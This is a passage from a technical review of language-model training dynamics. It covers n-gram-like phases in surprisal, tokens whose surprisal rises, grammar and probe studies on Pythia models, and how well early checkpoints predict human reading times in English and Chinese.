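The researchers attribute this to models never really learning many of the improbable ones. Suppose a token's surprisal dips from 15.6 to 15.0 bits in the unigram phase and then climbs for the rest of training. Its halfway mark is 15.3 bits, which it passes almost at once. A probable 5-gram that starts at the same surprisal might keep improving until it reaches 2 bits, so it would take much longer to reach its halfway mark of 8.8 bits.

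To check this, the researchers examined the 122 tokens that were in both the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% for age of acquisition. Of these, 89% reached their lowest surprisal in the first 1,000 steps and then rose by more than 2.5 bits, with further fluctuations. For 96%, surprisal never fell more than 5% below that of a random guess. The overall effect is tiny, at 0.1 points of explained variance, so a small number of such tokens is enough to produce it.

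In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) argue that a halfway threshold works only for curves that move more or less steadily in one direction. They count a word as learned when its curve settles. The second "is" would then count as learned after its surprisal falls for the last time. But a token that stayed at 15.6 bits throughout would also look settled, so the level of surprisal still matters.

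Ficarra and colleagues also object that a word's surprisal is measured only where that word occurs. A model that gave "is" a high probability everywhere would have low surprisal for every "is", without having learned anything about how to use it. They therefore also measure the probability a model gives to a word where a different word occurs.

### Tokens that rise before they fall

Chang and colleagues' models all had 124 million parameters. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) had earlier studied single tokens in six OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It took 102,350 tokens in context from old books, fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity (1 divided by its probability) over training, and classed the token by the line's slope as upward, downward or stagnated. About 40% of tokens fluctuated too much to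 fit any class.

In every model, the perplexity of some tokens rose during training. When tokens rose in perplexity in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first 10% of training, their perplexity in larger models rose and then fell. Tokens whose perplexity rose in the 175-billion-parameter model after the same point were still falling in perplexity in smaller models.

Size seems to matter mainly because larger models reach lower perplexity. When Xia and colleagues plotted the curves against each model's overall perplexity on test text, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. The main exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model's curve for the upward tokens chosen from its own results, which kept rising where the larger models' curves turned down. This may be partly because choosing tokens that rose in one model also picks up that model's random fluctuations.

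These rises probably come later in training than the ones that follow the unigram phase. OPT models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the first 10% of training is 30 billion, and the earliest checkpoints come after at least 1 billion. The unigram peak came after 33 million tokens in Chang and colleagues' runs and after a few hundred million in Pythia. Xia and colleagues found no clear pattern in the parts of speech or positions of the upward tokens, but most of the stagnated tokens were punctuation, function words or the later parts of split words.

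In Chang and colleagues' smaller models, tokens rarely recovered fully after a large rise in surprisal. Only 269 of the million tokens were in both the top 5% for forgettability and the bottom 5% for final surprisal, compared with about 2,500 expected if the two measures were unrelated. Of these 269, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. Another 32 tokens had very low forgettability and very high final surprisal, and most of them stayed near their starting surprisal.

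A token's surprisal can also rise after the training text changes. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. Loss fell on 26% of about 320,000 test tokens, rose on 12%, stayed low on 51% and stayed high on 11%. These percentages may not apply to ordinary pre-training, which doesn't involve such a change in text.

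### "Forgetting" in a model that is improving

A lasting rise in surprisal means only that the model now gives less probability to the token that occurred. Researchers often call this "forgetting", but the word is misleading here. Chang and colleagues measured surprisal on text that the models had never trained on, so the models had no memory of those passages to lose.

The second "is" shows why this can be an improvement. Suppose a model moves from unigram to bigram predictions, and consider 4,096 places where the previous word is "is". In one of them the next word is "is" again, and its surprisal rises by 5 bits. If "a" makes up 1/64 of all text but follows "is" one time in eight, its surprisal falls from 6 bits to 3 in 512 of these places, a total reduction of 1,536 bits. Surprisal also rises for other words that rarely follow "is", but the bigram probabilities are the best predictions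 from the previous word alone, so the total surprisal across all these places has to fall.

Xia and colleagues found something similar with whole passages. They generated text that a small model assigned a higher probability than a large one did, by subtracting the large model's probabilities from the small model's. The passages were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great", which should have high surprisal for a model that has learned what usually follows "fortunately". The 1.3-billion-parameter model got better at predicting these passages and then got worse, while the smallest model only got better.

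Sometimes, though, a prediction gets worse because the model has learned one useful behavior before another that should limit it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go shopping together, John hands a drink to someone, and the model has to name that person. The right answer is "Mary", because the sentence has already mentioned John twice. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 32% of cases, although guessing would give 50%. By the end of training, it was nearly always right. Average loss on ordinary text fell throughout this dip in accuracy, which recurred in all nine repeated runs that the researchers checked.

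They traced part of the error to attention heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' output with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the model's preference moved back towards the right answer. The head that later suppresses the repeated name was barely active at that stage. The test only compares the two names, so the surprisal of "Mary" may have been falling while the probability of "John" rose faster.

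## What else do models learn while their predictions resemble n-grams?

A model's surprisals can closely follow token frequency even after it has begun to learn grammar. Tokens differ so much in frequency that a small effect of grammar on surprisal hardly changes the correlation between surprisal and frequency. To detect that effect, we need tests that compare two very similar sentences or measurements of what goes on inside the model.

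### Grammar tests with pairs of sentences

The usual test of grammar uses minimal pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one respect, and only one is acceptable. For example, "Galileo had talked to Bell" is acceptable, but "This car had talked to Bell" is not. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP, a standard collection for English, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests a different point of grammar.

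Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tracked the accuracy of small transformers on all 67 sets during training. Some models learned faster than others, so the researchers compared checkpoints that predicted ordinary text equally well. At these checkpoints, the accuracies of two sizes of GPT-2 correlated above 0.9 across the sets, so both sizes did well or badly on the same points of grammar at each stage.

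The researchers also ran the tests on n-gram models. A unigram model got every pair right in seven sets and 98.1% right in an eighth, but got every pair wrong in eight others, because it always picks the sentence with the more common words. In one set, always picking "he" or "she" over "himself" or "herself" gives a perfect score. From the start, the smallest GPT-2 did well on six of the eight sets that the unigram model solved, as expected if it was following word frequency. But it also did well on four of the eight sets that the unigram model failed completely, so it must have been using some context, at a stage when such models often generate a single word over and over.

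To find out what kind of context the model was using, Choshen and colleagues trained two altered GPT-2 models that ignored word order. One used all the preceding words and the other only the last five. Early in training, the ordinary model's results across the 67 sets resembled those of the altered models more than those of any n-gram model. The n-gram models became the better match only later. The ordinary model apparently learned to use the words in the context before it learned to use their order, which fits the early effect of semantic similarity in Michaelov and colleagues' regressions. However, the altered models are also neural networks, so they may have resembled the ordinary one for other reasons.

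At least for grammar, similar accuracy isn't enough to make a neural model closely resemble an n-gram model. This bears on the objection that a neural model will resemble whichever n-gram model predicts about as well as it does. Neural models were most alike on the grammar tests when their average accuracies matched, but matching a 5-gram model's accuracy didn't make GPT-2 resemble it most.

### Skills that improve in parallel

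Models can learn many skills at the same time even if they master them in a consistent order. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and gave them 96 tests every 100 steps. All the models finished above chance on 64 of the tests. The researchers ranked these by how long each model took to reach 90% of its final accuracy, and the rankings of different models had an average correlation of 0.743. Accuracy was already improving on 95% of the tests within the first 300 steps, including those that took longest to learn.

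Early improvement is only weak evidence of grammar, because a model can often find the right answer by a cruder method. Matching the verb to the nearest noun works in "The cat of the lady is hungry", where both nouns are singular, but fails in "The cats of the lady are hungry". In the hardest construction for which Evanson and colleagues made this comparison, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. By the end of training, their models scored above chance on this construction overall, but not on sentences whose two nouns differed in number. GPT-2 large, trained on about 220 times as much text, got more than 75% of those sentences right.

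Word frequency can also dominate these tests early in training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B always preferred singular verbs at steps 256 and 512, whatever the subject. By step 2,000, ten runs of Pythia-410M had a median accuracy of 96.9%. Evanson and colleagues trained models that at first preferred plural verbs. Both preferences could come from frequency, since singular "is" is more common than "are", while plural "know" is more common than "knows".

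### Familiar phrases before new ones

If a model first handles grammar by memorizing word sequences, it should do better on phrases it has seen. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, using models with 35 to 130 million parameters during their first 2,000 training steps, or about 200 million tokens. For each minimal pair, they extracted the shortest phrase containing both the point of grammar and the words needed to judge it, then checked whether either version appeared word for word in the training text.

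In five sets of pairs, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. The delay was short for regular subject-verb agreement and longer for irregular participles. Splitting the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes rarely produced delays as long. But phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and the random splits don't control for this. The researchers also selected sets where they could measure a delay, and left out a sixth set that showed none. The result fits the idea that models rely on n-grams early in training, but it doesn't prove that seeing the exact phrases caused the models to learn them sooner.

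*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that models also learn a range of simple tasks in a similar order, with combined skills depending on simpler ones. *CxMP* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved about 80% of BLiMP by 50 billion tokens and then gained only a point or two, but took longer to learn what grammatical constructions mean. They reached this BLiMP plateau after roughly 90 times as many tokens as Pythia-410M needed to reach its closest match with token frequencies. Much of grammar learning therefore happens after the unigram phase, even if it starts earlier.

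### Measuring concepts inside the model

Grammar tests and surprisal both depend on a model's outputs. To look for information in its hidden states, researchers often use a linear probe, a small classifier that they train while keeping the model's own weights fixed. To detect plural subjects, for instance, a probe calculates:

score = (hidden state · probe weights) + constant

A linear probe scores a hidden state with a weighted sum of its values and answers "plural" if the score is positive. If the probe also works on sentences it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information about grammatical number that a weighted sum can extract.

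Wang and colleagues measured when the predictions of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B came closest to token frequencies. They also trained probes for 12 concepts at the same 19 checkpoints. Five are n-gram statistics, such as a token's log frequency. Four concern syntax, including part of speech and the grammatical relation between words. The other three concern meaning, namely the types of named entities, nouns and verbs.

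A probe could simply memorise a label for each word, so the researchers trained control probes on random labels and subtracted their scores. They also wanted to know when the training loss was sensitive to each concept, which they measured with what they call Concept Energy:

1. Find the directions in the hidden state that the probe uses.
2. Calculate the gradient of the next-token loss for the hidden state, meaning how much the loss would change if each entry changed slightly.
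3. Find the share of the squared gradient that lies along the probe's directions, averaged over many positions in a text. Divide it by the share that the same number of random directions would get.
4. Take the logarithm in base two and subtract the result for the control probe.

A hidden state in Pythia-410M has 1,024 entries, and the part-of-speech probe uses 15 directions. Fifteen random directions would account for an average of 15/1,024, or about 1.5%, of the squared gradient. If the real probe's directions accounted for 3% and the control probe's for 1.5%, the Concept Energy would be 1 bit. From step 64 on, the median Concept Energy for part of speech was 0.38 bits, so the real directions accounted for about 1.3 times as much of the squared gradient as the control directions.

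Concept Energy for the seven concepts that involve sorting words into classes mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. Both models' predictions also came closest to token frequencies in this period, so the loss was already sensitive to syntax and meaning while the outputs most resembled those of a unigram model. In Pythia-1B, the energy for unigram and bigram probabilities began rising earlier, at step 16, when the energy for most other concepts was near zero.

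Wang and colleagues compared when Concept Energy peaked with when both models' predictions diverged least from unigram, bigram and trigram predictions. In all six comparisons, the first clear energy peak came before the point of lowest divergence. The models then moved away from the unigram distribution, but probes could still recover token frequency. At the end of training, the best probe of Pythia-1B accounted for 89% of the variation in log frequency among tokens it hadn't trained on. It accounted for 63% of the variation in how much the previous token changes a token's log-probability, but only 18% of the variation in the further change from the token before that. Linear probes may miss trigram information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

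The order of internal events is less certain. The first energy peak preceded the steepest improvement in the probe for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and nine in Pythia-1B. But the step at which half of a concept's total energy had accumulated preceded that improvement for only four concepts in each model. Nearly half of the layers' energy curves also had more than one peak, so a single date can be misleading.

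### Subject number in hidden states and outputs

Subject-verb agreement allows a direct comparison between hidden states and outputs. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues found that a probe for whether the coming verb would be singular or plural improved most steeply around step 297, while the model's performance on BLiMP's agreement tests improved most steeply around step 1,414. These steps are midpoints between saved checkpoints, and the two measurements used different sentences. A rule that used only the last word before the verb would have got 84.7% of the probe's test sentences right. The probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps, so much of its earlier improvement could have come from the last word.

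He and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing probes and outputs on the same prompts, such as "The keys to the cabinet". The outputs count as correct if "are" gets a higher probability than "is". In one set of prompts, a fixed phrase such as "to the cabinet" follows the subject, and in the other the phrase varies more:

| Model and prompts | Probe at step 512 | Outputs at step 512 | Outputs at step 2,000 |
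|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fixed phrases | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, varied phrases | 98% | 48% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B, fixed phrases | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, varied phrases | 95% | 49% | 90% |

On the untrained models, the same probes scored between 43% and 60%, so the models had learned to represent subject number by step 512. The researchers call information "available" when a probe can decode it and "natively expressed" when the model's own outputs are correct.

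A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a hidden state has two entries and is (3, 1) after a plural subject and (3, −1) after a singular one. The second entry encodes number, and the first is the same in every context. The model's preference for "are" over "is" depends on the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix:

| Row of "are" minus row of "is" | Preference for "are" after a plural | Preference for "are" after a singular |
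|---|---|---|
| Early: (−1, 0.5) | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Later: (−0.2, 1) | 0.4 | −1.6 |

Early on, both preferences are negative, so the model always chooses "is" and scores 50% on a balanced test. But a probe that reads the second entry scores 100%. The shared first entry hides the information about number, and it has the same role here as the average hidden state through which models learn token frequencies.

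In the early row of this example, the odds of "are" against "is" are 2.7 times as high after a plural as after a singular, so the outputs already reflect subject number. Surprisal would detect this, but a test that only checks which verb is more probable doesn't. This is a weakness in the comparison, because we can't tell from the accuracies in the first table whether Pythia's outputs at step 512 contained a weak signal of this kind or none at all. The delay in surprisal may therefore be shorter than the delay in accuracy.

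The best evidence about surprisal itself comes from swapping unembedding matrices. He and colleagues took hidden states from one Pythia-1B checkpoint and calculated predictions with the matrix from another. On English text, the step-512 matrix lowered the loss for step-256 hidden states by only 0.07 bits per token, and the step-1,000 matrix lowered the loss for step-512 hidden states by 0.09 bits. On a collection of nine languages that was only 2.3% English, the step-1,000 matrix lowered the loss by 2.2 bits for step-256 hidden states and 0.2 bits for step-512 hidden states. Pythia trained on mostly English text, so the matrix probably lags furthest behind the hidden states for tokens that were rare in training. Swapping tests only matrices from the model's own training, and another matrix might lower the loss further for the same hidden states.

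### Changing when the unembedding matrix learns

The unembedding matrix, which He and colleagues call the readout, changes most in an early period of its own. They described every token's row at 32 checkpoints as a combination of a few shared directions, or features. They then looked for the period when several kinds of change coincided, such as features growing, shrinking and rotating. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, this fell between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. Learning-rate warm-up ended during the same period, at step 1,430. In OLMo 2, the strongest such period came 1 to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but it wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

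The rows of the output weights also became organised by meaning. The researchers trained probes to recognise 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from these rows in Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from 50% before pre-training to 87% at the end, and accuracy on 33 of the categories improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. Broad categories of meaning were therefore forming in the output weights during the unigram phase or soon after it.

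To test whether the matrix's own learning speed affects these dates, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of that matrix:

| Learning rate of the matrix | Median step at which features peak | Loss at step 128, compared with normal | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 128 | 1.3 bits higher | 4.91 bits |
| Normal | 64 | – | 4.88 bits |
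| Four times normal | 32 | 1.7 bits lower | 4.86 bits |

A faster matrix developed earlier and greatly lowered the early loss, but it made almost no difference by the end of the 10-billion-token runs. It also closed the gap between probes and outputs sooner when the task was predicting how common the next token would be. Halving the warm-up left the median peak at step 64.

The researchers didn't compare these models with n-gram models, but Pythia matches token frequencies most closely somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and at step 128 the slowest and fastest versions differed by 3 bits per token. Models also learn token frequencies largely through this matrix, so changing its learning rate very likely moves the unigram peak as well. The size of the effect in larger models is uncertain, because each setting had only one run and the matrix makes up about 42% of these small models, compared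 with about 10% of Pythia-1B.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In one test by He and colleagues, the prompt asks which of two numbers is greater. A probe of Pythia-6.9B predicted the answer 86% of the time before the model was trained. An untrained model can't compare numbers, but its hidden states still differ depending on which numbers are in the prompt, and the probe can learn the comparison from those differences. By the end of training, the probe was almost perfect, while the model's own outputs were right only 63% of the time.

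To test whether a model uses some information, we have to remove it and see what changes. He and colleagues did this for subject number in Pythia-1B at step 1,000. They used the final unembedding matrix to find eight directions that distinguish the right verb from the wrong one, then removed them from the hidden states. The model's accuracy with its own unembedding matrix fell from 78% to 50%. This is good evidence that the model was using information along those directions at step 1,000, but by then it already chose the right verb most of the time. At step 512, when the gap was widest, we know only that the hidden states contained the information.

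The delay isn't universal either. On BLiMP's tests of words like "himself" and "herself", Pythia-6.9B's hidden states and outputs improved together. Between steps 512 and 2,000, the probe on its hidden states went from 63% to 85%, while its outputs went from 48% to 90%.

### Dating a phase by surprisal

The n-gram phases describe a model's predictions, which surprisal measures directly. A model's surprisals can most resemble those of a bigram model at step 1,000 even if a probe finds subject number at step 512, so it would be wrong to conclude from the resemblance that the model had learned nothing beyond bigrams by step 1,000. In Pythia-410M, output tests detect subject-verb agreement after nearly five times as many steps as a probe does, though measuring surprisal might narrow that gap.

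The hidden states also progress from particular tokens to more general patterns, so this order isn't just a product of the unembedding matrix. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks features in Pythia-1B's hidden states and finds that many early ones detect specific tokens or irregular forms such as "woman". Later ones respond to groups of words with the same grammatical function, such as "many" and other words that call for a plural, though the two kinds of learning overlap.

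For studies of early training, He and colleagues suggest reporting three results for the same hidden states: the accuracy of the model's outputs, the accuracy of a probe compared with its accuracy before training, and the best result with unembedding matrices from other checkpoints. If the outputs alone suggest that a model learned something late, researchers could then trace the delay to the hidden states, the unembedding matrix or both.

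## Does resemblance to n-grams explain why early checkpoints predict human reading best?

People generally take longer to read words with higher surprisal, so researchers use language models to predict reading times. The predictions are best when the model is less than 1% of the way through training. The Pythia models predict reading times best near step 1,000, around when their surprisal most closely matches bigram and trigram statistics. After that, their predictions of reading times get worse even though they keep getting better at predicting text. Resemblance to n-grams could plausibly explain this for English, but a recent test with Chinese readers shows that it can't be the whole explanation.

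### Measuring the fit to reading times

In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and a computer records the time between presses. Eye trackers allow several more detailed measures:

- **First fixation duration** is the length of the reader's first look at a word.
- **First-pass duration** runs until the eyes first leave the word.
- **Go-past duration** runs until the eyes move past the word, including any rereading of earlier text.
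- **Total reading time** also includes later returns to the word.

The simplest measure of fit is the correlation between surprisal and reading time. But long words take longer to read and are usually rarer, so their surprisal would correlate with reading time even if readers predicted nothing. Many researchers therefore fit two regressions. The baseline predicts reading times from properties such as word length and frequency, and the other regression adds surprisal. They then compare the log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each regression makes the observed times. For a simple regression on N reading times:

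gain in log-likelihood = (N/2) × ln(error variance without surprisal ÷ error variance with surprisal)

If surprisal reduces the error variance by only 0.1%, the gain on 384,905 reading times is about 193. The gain grows with the number of reading times, so gains from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) summarises earlier work which found that surprisal improves predictions of reading times in at least eleven languages. For years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. This pattern reversed in studies published from around 2022, which used larger models and much more training text, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026).

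### The best fit comes after about two billion tokens

In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) looked for the turning point in the eight original sizes of Pythia. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories (the Natural Stories corpus) and go-past durations from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials (the Dundee corpus).

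For most models, surprisal improved the regression's fit the most at step 1,000 on both corpora, after about two billion tokens. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the optimum could be anywhere between about one and four billion tokens. Model size made no systematic difference at step 1,000, but by the end of training every increase in size made the fit worse.

Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller models, the largest the size of Pythia-70M. The two largest again fitted reading times best at step 1,000, while some of the smaller ones peaked around step 2,000 and levelled off. The very smallest predicted reading times less well than slightly larger ones. A model apparently needs some capacity to learn what readers expect, but limited capacity also keeps it from predicting words much better than they do.

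*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) finds that larger models fit human reading worse even when their training text contains none of the stories and editorials that people read, so memorisation of those texts alone does not explain the effect. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) treats the worse fit of larger models as evidence against the long-standing assumption that a better model of text is also a better model of readers.

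### Rare words that models predict too well

Surprisal's fit to reading times gets worse mainly because of rare words. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) compared 25 models from four families, with up to 66 billion parameters, on about 681,000 reading times from four English corpora. When they divided the reading times in each corpus into five groups by word frequency, the disadvantage of larger models was greatest in the fifth with the rarest words.

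Oh and Linzen give "Tupelo" in "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" as an example of a rare word that a model might predict too well. Suppose an early checkpoint gives "Tupelo" a surprisal of 16 bits, a fully trained model gives it 2 bits, and a regression predicts 3 extra milliseconds of reading time per bit. Using the later surprisal lowers the predicted reading time by 42 milliseconds, even though readers who don't know where Elvis was born won't read the word any faster.

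Fitting a new regression to the later surprisals doesn't solve the problem. These surprisals are lower overall, so the regression assigns more reading time to each bit. It then tends to overestimate reading times for common words, whose surprisal has changed much less.

Oh and colleagues followed the same process through nine Pythia checkpoints. Up to step 256, the models mainly learned to predict common words. They then began to learn rarer ones, and until step 1,000 this made the predicted reading times for those words more accurate. After that, the errors in predicted reading times for rare words grew, most steeply for the larger models.

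To find out what context the larger models were using, the researchers limited fully trained models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Shorter contexts raised the surprisal of rare words most in the larger models, so these models had used distant text more. But even with nine tokens they predicted rare words better than the small models did, so their advantage also came from nearby words.

Context can lower a rare word's surprisal far more than a common word's, so a model's surprisal reflects word frequency less as the model learns to use context. Oh and Schuler (2025), in *Word Frequency Modulates the Effects of Model Size and Training Data Amount*, tested four Pythia models at five checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards. Adding word frequency to the reading-time regression helped more when the surprisals came from larger or longer-trained models. Readers still slow down for rare words whose surprisal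 these models have greatly reduced.

### The n-gram hypothesis

These results describe how models' predictions stop matching reading times, but not what kind of prediction readers make. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that short n-grams affect reading times in ordinary text. If this is right, early checkpoints fit reading times well because their surprisals resemble those of short n-gram models.

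Michaelov and Levy first tested n-gram models on the Provo corpus, which contains eye-tracking data for 55 short passages. They averaged the reading times for each of 2,449 words and correlated them with n-gram surprisals from six text collections, the largest containing trillions of tokens. Unigram and bigram surprisal generally correlated best with reading times. The two differed little except on first fixations, where bigrams did clearly better. The correlations fell steadily from trigrams to 5-grams.

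Larger collections should give more reliable n-gram counts, but they tended to make the correlations for trigrams and longer n-grams worse. This suggests that unreliable counts aren't the only reason long n-grams do badly, which supports the hypothesis. That inference fails if the larger collections also contain more of the Provo passages, which would make the surprisal of long n-grams in those passages much too low.

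Michaelov and Levy then followed all ten Pythia models through training. The models' surprisals generally correlated most strongly with reading times around step 1,000, when they were also most similar to n-gram surprisals. The researchers took each checkpoint's correlation with n-gram surprisal and its correlation with reading time, then calculated how strongly the two were correlated across checkpoints.

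They repeated the test on GECO, a corpus of 14 people reading an Agatha Christie novel, and with two more sets of models. These were the Mistral project's GPT-2 models and Gemstone, a set of 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters. The results for first-pass duration were:

| Models | Reading corpus | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
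| Pythia | GECO | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Mistral GPT-2 | Provo | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Mistral GPT-2 | GECO | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The unigram figures are much lower for Pythia because its unigram peak comes too early, between steps 64 and 256. The checkpoints that best predict reading times have already learned something about word order, so word frequency alone doesn't explain their advantage.

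These very high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because successive checkpoints aren't independent and any two smooth curves that rise and fall at about the same time will correlate strongly. Another quantity that peaks near step 1,000 could produce similar correlations for Pythia. The relation also looks much the same in three sets of models trained on different text, which is better evidence than the size of the correlations.

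The larger weakness is that Michaelov and Levy used raw correlations, without a baseline for word length or frequency. Even an untrained model gives higher surprisal to long, rare words, because its tokeniser splits them into several pieces. If every token is equally probable, a three-token word has three times the surprisal of a one-token word.

### What the timing of eye movements allows

Michaelov and Levy's reason for expecting n-grams to matter is that readers' eyes move on very quickly. The average first-pass duration is under 250 milliseconds. Preparing an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds, and the movement itself takes up to about 40. Suppose that someone reading "The cat sat quietly on the mat" spends 250 milliseconds on the second "the" and 250 on "mat". They must start preparing to leave "mat" no later than:

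250 + 40 + 250 − 110 = 430 milliseconds

after first looking at "the". (Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450.) At that point, the brain's N400 response to "the" is still under way. This electrical response occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears, and researchers associate it with activating the word's meaning. The brain seems to finish fitting the word into the sentence only later. The time spent on "mat" therefore can't depend on a complete understanding of everything before it, whereas an n-gram prediction requires only that the reader has recognised the previous words.

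The argument applies much more strongly to the latest word than to earlier ones. At the same reading speed, the reader first looked at "quietly" about a second before starting to leave "mat". They have had time to understand "the cat sat quietly" and could combine that with a shallower impression of "on the". A trigram model ignores "the cat sat quietly". Michaelov and Levy accept that earlier context may also matter, and they don't claim that n-grams fully explain prediction in reading.

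If the timing argument is right, better models should predict slower measures more accurately. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) compared Pythia surprisal with N400 data from nine studies and reading times from four datasets. The fit to reading times improved over the first two billion tokens and then got worse. The fit to the N400 was poor throughout those two billion tokens, then improved with both training and model size. The worsening fit to reading times therefore doesn't mean that later checkpoints are worse models of people in general.

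A similar pattern appears across the layers of a single model. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from the intermediate layers of 21 models by applying the unembedding matrix to those layers' hidden states. Their baseline included word length and frequency. For self-paced reading times from Natural Stories, the average gain in log-likelihood was more than three times as large for the first fifth of the layers as for the last fifth. The last layers did far better on a slower task in which readers of the same stories had to choose which of two words continued the text.

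Deeper layers also resembled a bigram model less, with a correlation of −0.92 between depth and resemblance. This supports the n-gram hypothesis with evidence that doesn't depend on the timing of changes during training. But early layers differ from late ones in many ways, and Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest a broader explanation, that limited working memory makes both readers and early layers use less of the context.

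Oh and Linzen likewise attribute the poor fit of large models to superhuman memory. An English-speaking child encounters at most about 100 million words by age 12, while the Llama 3 models were trained on as many as 15 trillion. The models also retain far more of the text they process than people do, including names and phrases from many pages earlier. On this view, n-gram models are too crude to describe readers, who are sensitive to longer contexts and can predict words in new combinations.

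If Oh and Linzen are right, a model with human-like knowledge and memory should fit reading times better than an n-gram-like checkpoint. But if short n-grams themselves shape reading times, that model could fit worse, even though it captures human prediction better overall, because readers' eyes would move on before most of that prediction took effect.

### When surprisal stands in for frequency

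*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compares surprisal from every saved checkpoint of Pythia-70M with human ratings of how original 15,155 metaphorical words seem in context. Frequency explains nearly all of an early checkpoint's apparent success at predicting these ratings.

The rank correlation between surprisal and novelty peaked at 0.62 at step 128, then settled at about 0.45. At step 128, surprisal also had a rank correlation of 0.95 with word frequency in Pythia's training text and 0.89 with frequency in general English. Frequency alone predicted novelty slightly better than surprisal did at any checkpoint, so the early peak doesn't show that a briefly trained model predicts words in a more human-like way.

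By a rough calculation, context added little. Frequency in the training text had a correlation of about 0.63 with novelty, and surprisal at step 128 had a correlation of about 0.95 with frequency. If surprisal were related to novelty only through frequency, we would expect a correlation between them of about 0.95 × 0.63 = 0.60, almost the same as the actual 0.62. Surprisal therefore predicts novelty best early in training mostly because that is when it most closely tracks unigram frequency.

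Reading times are a less extreme case, because the best checkpoint comes well after step 128. Oh, Yue and Schuler included frequency in their baseline, and what the models learned about rare words still reduced the errors in predicted reading times until step 1,000, so surprisal at that point must add something beyond a simple frequency effect. But Oh and Schuler left frequency out of their 2023 baseline, and they acknowledge that including it might move the peak. Any study that finds early checkpoints especially human-like should therefore first check whether word frequency predicts the human data just as well.

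### A test with Chinese readers

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, tested the n-gram hypothesis in Chinese, with word length and frequency in the baseline. They trained five Pythia-style models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text and compared 40 checkpoints of each model with three eye-tracking corpora: GECO-CN (30 readers of a detective novel), HKP (98 readers of news reports) and MECO (39 readers of encyclopedia-style passages).

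Surprisal improved the predictions at every checkpoint on all three corpora, but the effects of more training and larger models differed between corpora. In GECO-CN, the fit rose to a high plateau, and the largest model was best. For total reading time, its average gain in log-likelihood late in training was 2,642, compared with 1,216 for the smallest model. In HKP, the best model for total reading time had 160 million parameters, and every model with more than 14 million parameters got worse after an early peak. In MECO, the largest model ended up with the worst fit, with a gain of 28 compared with 100 for the smallest.

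Zhu and colleagues also measured how closely each checkpoint's surprisal correlated with trigram surprisal. In HKP, checkpoints that were more trigram-like predicted reading times better at every model size and on every measure. The same was true in MECO, except in one case, which showed practically no relation. In GECO-CN, the relation was negative for every model above 14 million parameters. After each model's best checkpoint, the relation was inconsistent, with eight negative correlations and seven positive.

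The table shows what happened to the 1.4-billion-parameter model between its peaks and the end of training:

| Corpus | Fall in correlation with trigrams | Loss of fit, first fixation | Loss of fit, first pass | Loss of fit, total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | 0.19 | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| HKP | 0.19 | 41% | 27% | 24% |
| MECO | 0.32 | 76% | 84% | 85% |

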